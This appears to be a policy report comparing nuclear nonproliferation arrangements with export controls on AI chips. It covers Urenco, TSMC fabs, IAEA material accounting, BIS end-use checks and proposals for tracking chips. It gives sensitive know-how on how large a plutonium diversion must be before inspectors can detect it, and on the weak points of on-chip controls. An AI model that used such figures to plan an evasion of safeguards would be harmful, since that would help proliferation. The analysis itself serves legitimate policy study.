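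Phone makers have long had something close to what fuel buyers were offered, which was the product without the plant that makes it. In May 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone processor that TSMC had made for it on a 3 nm process. The chip had 19 billion transistors, well below the 30 billion that American rules used to help tell phone chips from accelerators. Xiaomi got leading-edge chips without China having a leading-edge fab. But Huawei also bought from TSMC until it lost that supply in 2020. The American rule change of November 2026 gives more weight to where a chip's designer is based, so other Chinese companies have further reason to worry about losing their supply.

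### Urenco's shared plants and sealed centrifuges

In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together. Their joint company, Urenco, now enriches uranium in all three countries and in New Mexico. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously before its technology goes anywhere else. The Dutch used this rule to keep Urenco's centrifuges out of West Germany's sale to Brazil. Germany has an enrichment plant on its soil under this arrangement, but it would have trouble using the plant for weapons without its partners noticing.

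Urenco's plants also work as black boxes. A separate company, owned jointly by Urenco and France's Orano, makes the centrifuges and supplies them as sealed units. Plant staff can watch pressures and flows and replace equipment outside the centrifuges, but they do not learn how to make a rotor that survives the speeds at which it spins. France accepted these terms for its own new plant, although it had been enriching uranium since the 1960s.

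Sealing the centrifuges protects their designs only at the plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs for Pakistan while working for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco. Hosts can also learn how to handle uranium hexafluoride and keep a cascade stable without opening a centrifuge. Russia built centrifuge plants in China from the 1990s, and by the early 2010s China was running its own centrifuges on a commercial scale. Chinese scientists had been studying the technology since the late 1950s, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the Russian machines.

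A host that seized the plant could use the centrifuges without understanding how they work. A plant with a capacity of 400,000 SWU a year could supply about three large reactors, which is roughly the size that would suit the proposed Saudi programme. At 5,800 SWU for each significant quantity, it could in theory produce one every five days once its new operators had rearranged the cascades. Centrifuges run for years with little attention, so withdrawing the foreign staff might not stop them. The owner could install a means of disabling them from abroad, but the host would then know that the owner could also cut off its fuel supply.

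Russia offers shared ownership without a plant on the partner's soil. In 2007 it set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk as a company in which other countries could buy shares, and Kazakhstan joined that year. Russia said its partners would get enriched uranium but no enrichment technology. The partners have no plant to seize, but they also have no more control over deliveries than Iran had as a shareholder in Eurodif. Ukraine later bought a tenth of the company, but the stake gave it no useful security of supply when Russia invaded in 2022.

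### What a host gets from a TSMC fab

TSMC owns its Arizona plants outright and holds most of the shares in its Kumamoto and Dresden ventures. Like Urenco, it keeps control of the technology, but it cannot seal a fab in the same way. Local engineers have to adjust the machines and track down defects, so before the Arizona plant opened, TSMC trained several hundred Americans in Taiwan, each in part of a process with more than a thousand steps.

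Engineers can take that knowledge to a competitor. TSMC twice sued SMIC for stealing trade secrets, and in 2009 SMIC agreed to pay $200 million and give TSMC shares. But hiring a competitor's engineers is usually legal. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and the company began making 14 nm chips two years later. Neither route required a TSMC fab in China. Stolen chip technology also loses its value faster than centrifuge designs do. Pakistan could make bomb material with 1970s centrifuges, but a fab that copied a rival's ten-year-old process would be several generations behind.

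A seized fab would be much less useful than a seized enrichment plant. A fab needs spare parts, pure chemicals and regular visits from foreign toolmakers, and its customers could stop sending designs. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan.

These foreign-owned fabs do not prevent their hosts from obtaining the restricted product. TSMC's Arizona plant has made wafers for Nvidia's accelerators, which was one of the U.S. government's aims for the plant. TSMC's fab in Nanjing is the closest equivalent to a black-box enrichment plant in a country that the United States does want to restrict. It makes 16 and 28 nm chips in China, and the United States can limit its upgrades by refusing it equipment.

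In principle, TSMC could also run a 3 nm fab in China that made only phone processors. It would control the masks, so it would know whether anyone was printing accelerators. No government has proposed this. Washington would fear that Beijing might take over the machines or hire away the staff. Beijing wants Chinese companies to own the fabs and make the tools, but this arrangement would give it a supplier that Washington could still shut down.

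### What nuclear inspectors measure

An IAEA inspector at a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk works much like an auditor. The operator declares what came in, what went out and what remains, and the inspector checks the figures with independent measurements. The result is the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

With perfect measurements, the result would be zero unless material had been lost or stolen. In a reprocessing plant the plutonium is dissolved in acid, spread through pipes and tanks, and partly stuck to equipment, so the result is almost never zero. The IAEA's reference value for the error at such a plant is 1 percent. Japan's planned plant would separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the error would be 80 kilograms.

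The loss would have to be even larger for inspectors to be confident that it was real. If they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of catching a diversion, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the measurement error, or 264 kilograms (33 significant quantities). Taking stock every month lowers the detectable loss to about 22 kilograms, because the error then applies to only 667 kilograms at a time. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and repeated smaller thefts could go undetected.

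Real plants have had this problem. In 2003 Japan announced that its pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, then cut the figure to 59 kilograms after reviewing the records. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell, and staff didn't find the leak until April 2005, months after it began. Nobody stole anything in either case, but the Thorp leak alone amounted to about 20 significant quantities.

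Besides checking the accounts, inspectors use cameras, seals and unannounced visits, and at Rokkasho they have an on-site laboratory. A thief would have to get past all of these as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

Enrichment plants are easier to audit because the uranium moves in cylinders that inspectors can weigh. The IAEA's reference error for these plants is 0.2 percent. A plant serving ten large reactors takes in about 13 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, so the error is 26 kilograms. The smallest detectable loss is about 86 kilograms, a little more than one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge plants agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls at short notice, but limited what they could see of the machines.

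Accurate accounting of nuclear material is little help if a government decides to make bomb material openly. In *Falling Behind*, Sokolski (2008) argues that the IAEA cannot prevent an enrichment or reprocessing plant from switching to bomb material overnight. He wants the agency to admit that it can only monitor such plants, and to use the word "safeguard" only where it can warn other governments in time for them to act. He also complains that it left cameras unattended for 90 days or more and often couldn't tell from Vienna whether they were working. The agency has since linked many more of its instruments to its headquarters, but this does not change how quickly a plant could make bomb material. The agency's supporters reply that it found North Korea, Iraq and Iran in breach and reported them to the Security Council, so the weakness lies in how governments respond to the warning.

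### Checking where chips go and what they do

For chips, BIS uses end-use checks. Its officers visit a foreign buyer before a licence is granted, or after delivery, to see whether the company is genuine and the goods are where the exporter said they would be. In the mid-2020s it had only about a dozen such officers posted abroad. China's commerce ministry must approve each visit there. Since October 2022, a government that holds up a check for 60 days has risked having its companies put on a warning list and then, 60 days later, made subject to a full licence requirement.

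CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls BIS chronically understaffed and says it mostly punishes violations after they happen. According to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026), Nvidia announced larger export control programmes of its own in November 2026. A seller knows its customers better than a visiting official does, but it also has a financial interest in keeping them.

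Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, because they are solid objects with serial numbers, while plutonium can get stuck in pipes. But an accelerator can be where it should be and still be doing forbidden work for someone in another country. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that, in general, the more widely useful a technology is, the less a control on any particular use can achieve.

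Some proposals would therefore build part of the check into the chip. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would have BIS set stricter export conditions for chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse and looser ones for the rest, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build in protection. O'Keefe also considers hardware that would block risky uses, but cautions that nobody knows how well it would withstand a well-funded attacker. A government trying to get around the block would be such an attacker, with many chips to study in its own laboratory.

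*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations used to train an AI model, track AI chips, and verify what they are doing. Current AI applications would remain available. The treaty would give chip inspectors an agreed limit to enforce, which they now lack. According to the paper, new development methods could weaken the cap by making it possible to produce a dangerous model with less computing.

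Tracking works only if no large stock of chips goes unregistered, so it has to start where the chips are made. For this reason, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that inspectors monitor the chip supply chain. They could count wafers exactly at a fab, but they would also have to know which chips were on them, since a small share of a large order of phone chips could hide tens of thousands of accelerators.

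Inspectors could look for unusually large chips, but designers can split an accelerator into smaller pieces. They could check the masks, but they would then see every customer's secrets. Packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory plants, which serve mostly AI, would probably be better places to watch. But finding an accelerator would not by itself prove misuse, because accelerators are ordinary products that hospitals and banks buy. The operator of a plant licensed to make reactor fuel, by contrast, would have to explain any highly enriched uranium found there.

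### The dispute over nuclear precedents for AI

Researchers disagree about whether any of this nuclear experience is a good guide to AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it is not. It says that AI has uses throughout the economy and that better AI brings gradual advantages, whereas a country's first bomb transforms its position. It also says that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a few suppliers can withhold. The article cites large-scale chip smuggling and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up with the current leaders.

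The argument about inputs is the weakest of these. Uranium is widely traded, but enrichment capacity is scarce, and four suppliers dominate it. Only one company sells EUV machines. Chips are also easier to control because of the quantities involved. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 may be enough for a bomb, while the largest training runs need tens of thousands of accelerators and the power to run them, so a chip smuggler has to move far more goods to make a difference.

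The argument that AI has many uses is much harder to answer. Governments can ban nearly all trade in highly enriched uranium because few civilians want it, whereas many want AI chips. O'Keefe, who compares controlling AI chips to controlling this uranium, concedes that this difference is the most glaring flaw in the comparison.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others study nuclear failures to learn what to avoid or use old plans for international control to show that bold proposals can be seriously considered. This is a persuasive defence of drawing on nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying a particular institution. Most of the reviewed works on an "IAEA for AI" stress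 the limits of that model.

Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms treaties, thinks checks on AI could become manageable if they focused on hardware and if governments developed the methods in advance. Hickey concludes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that inspectors need permitted and forbidden systems to look different. That supports treating packaging and memory plants separately from logic fabs, where the same line can make chips for both phones and AI.

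The precedent also suggests that rivalry need not rule out common limits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell reactors while jointly supporting non-proliferation. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, are less hopeful. They note that Moscow rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers yet share any comparable view of AI.

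Chips for Peace would face the same difficulty as the Baruch Plan, because countries without advanced fabs would accept limits while countries with them kept their lead. O'Keefe would give recipient countries the main say in choosing the benefits. Critics of the fuel bank had complained that suppliers wrote most of the proposals, so this change might win more support, but it would not satisfy a government that asked for a fab.
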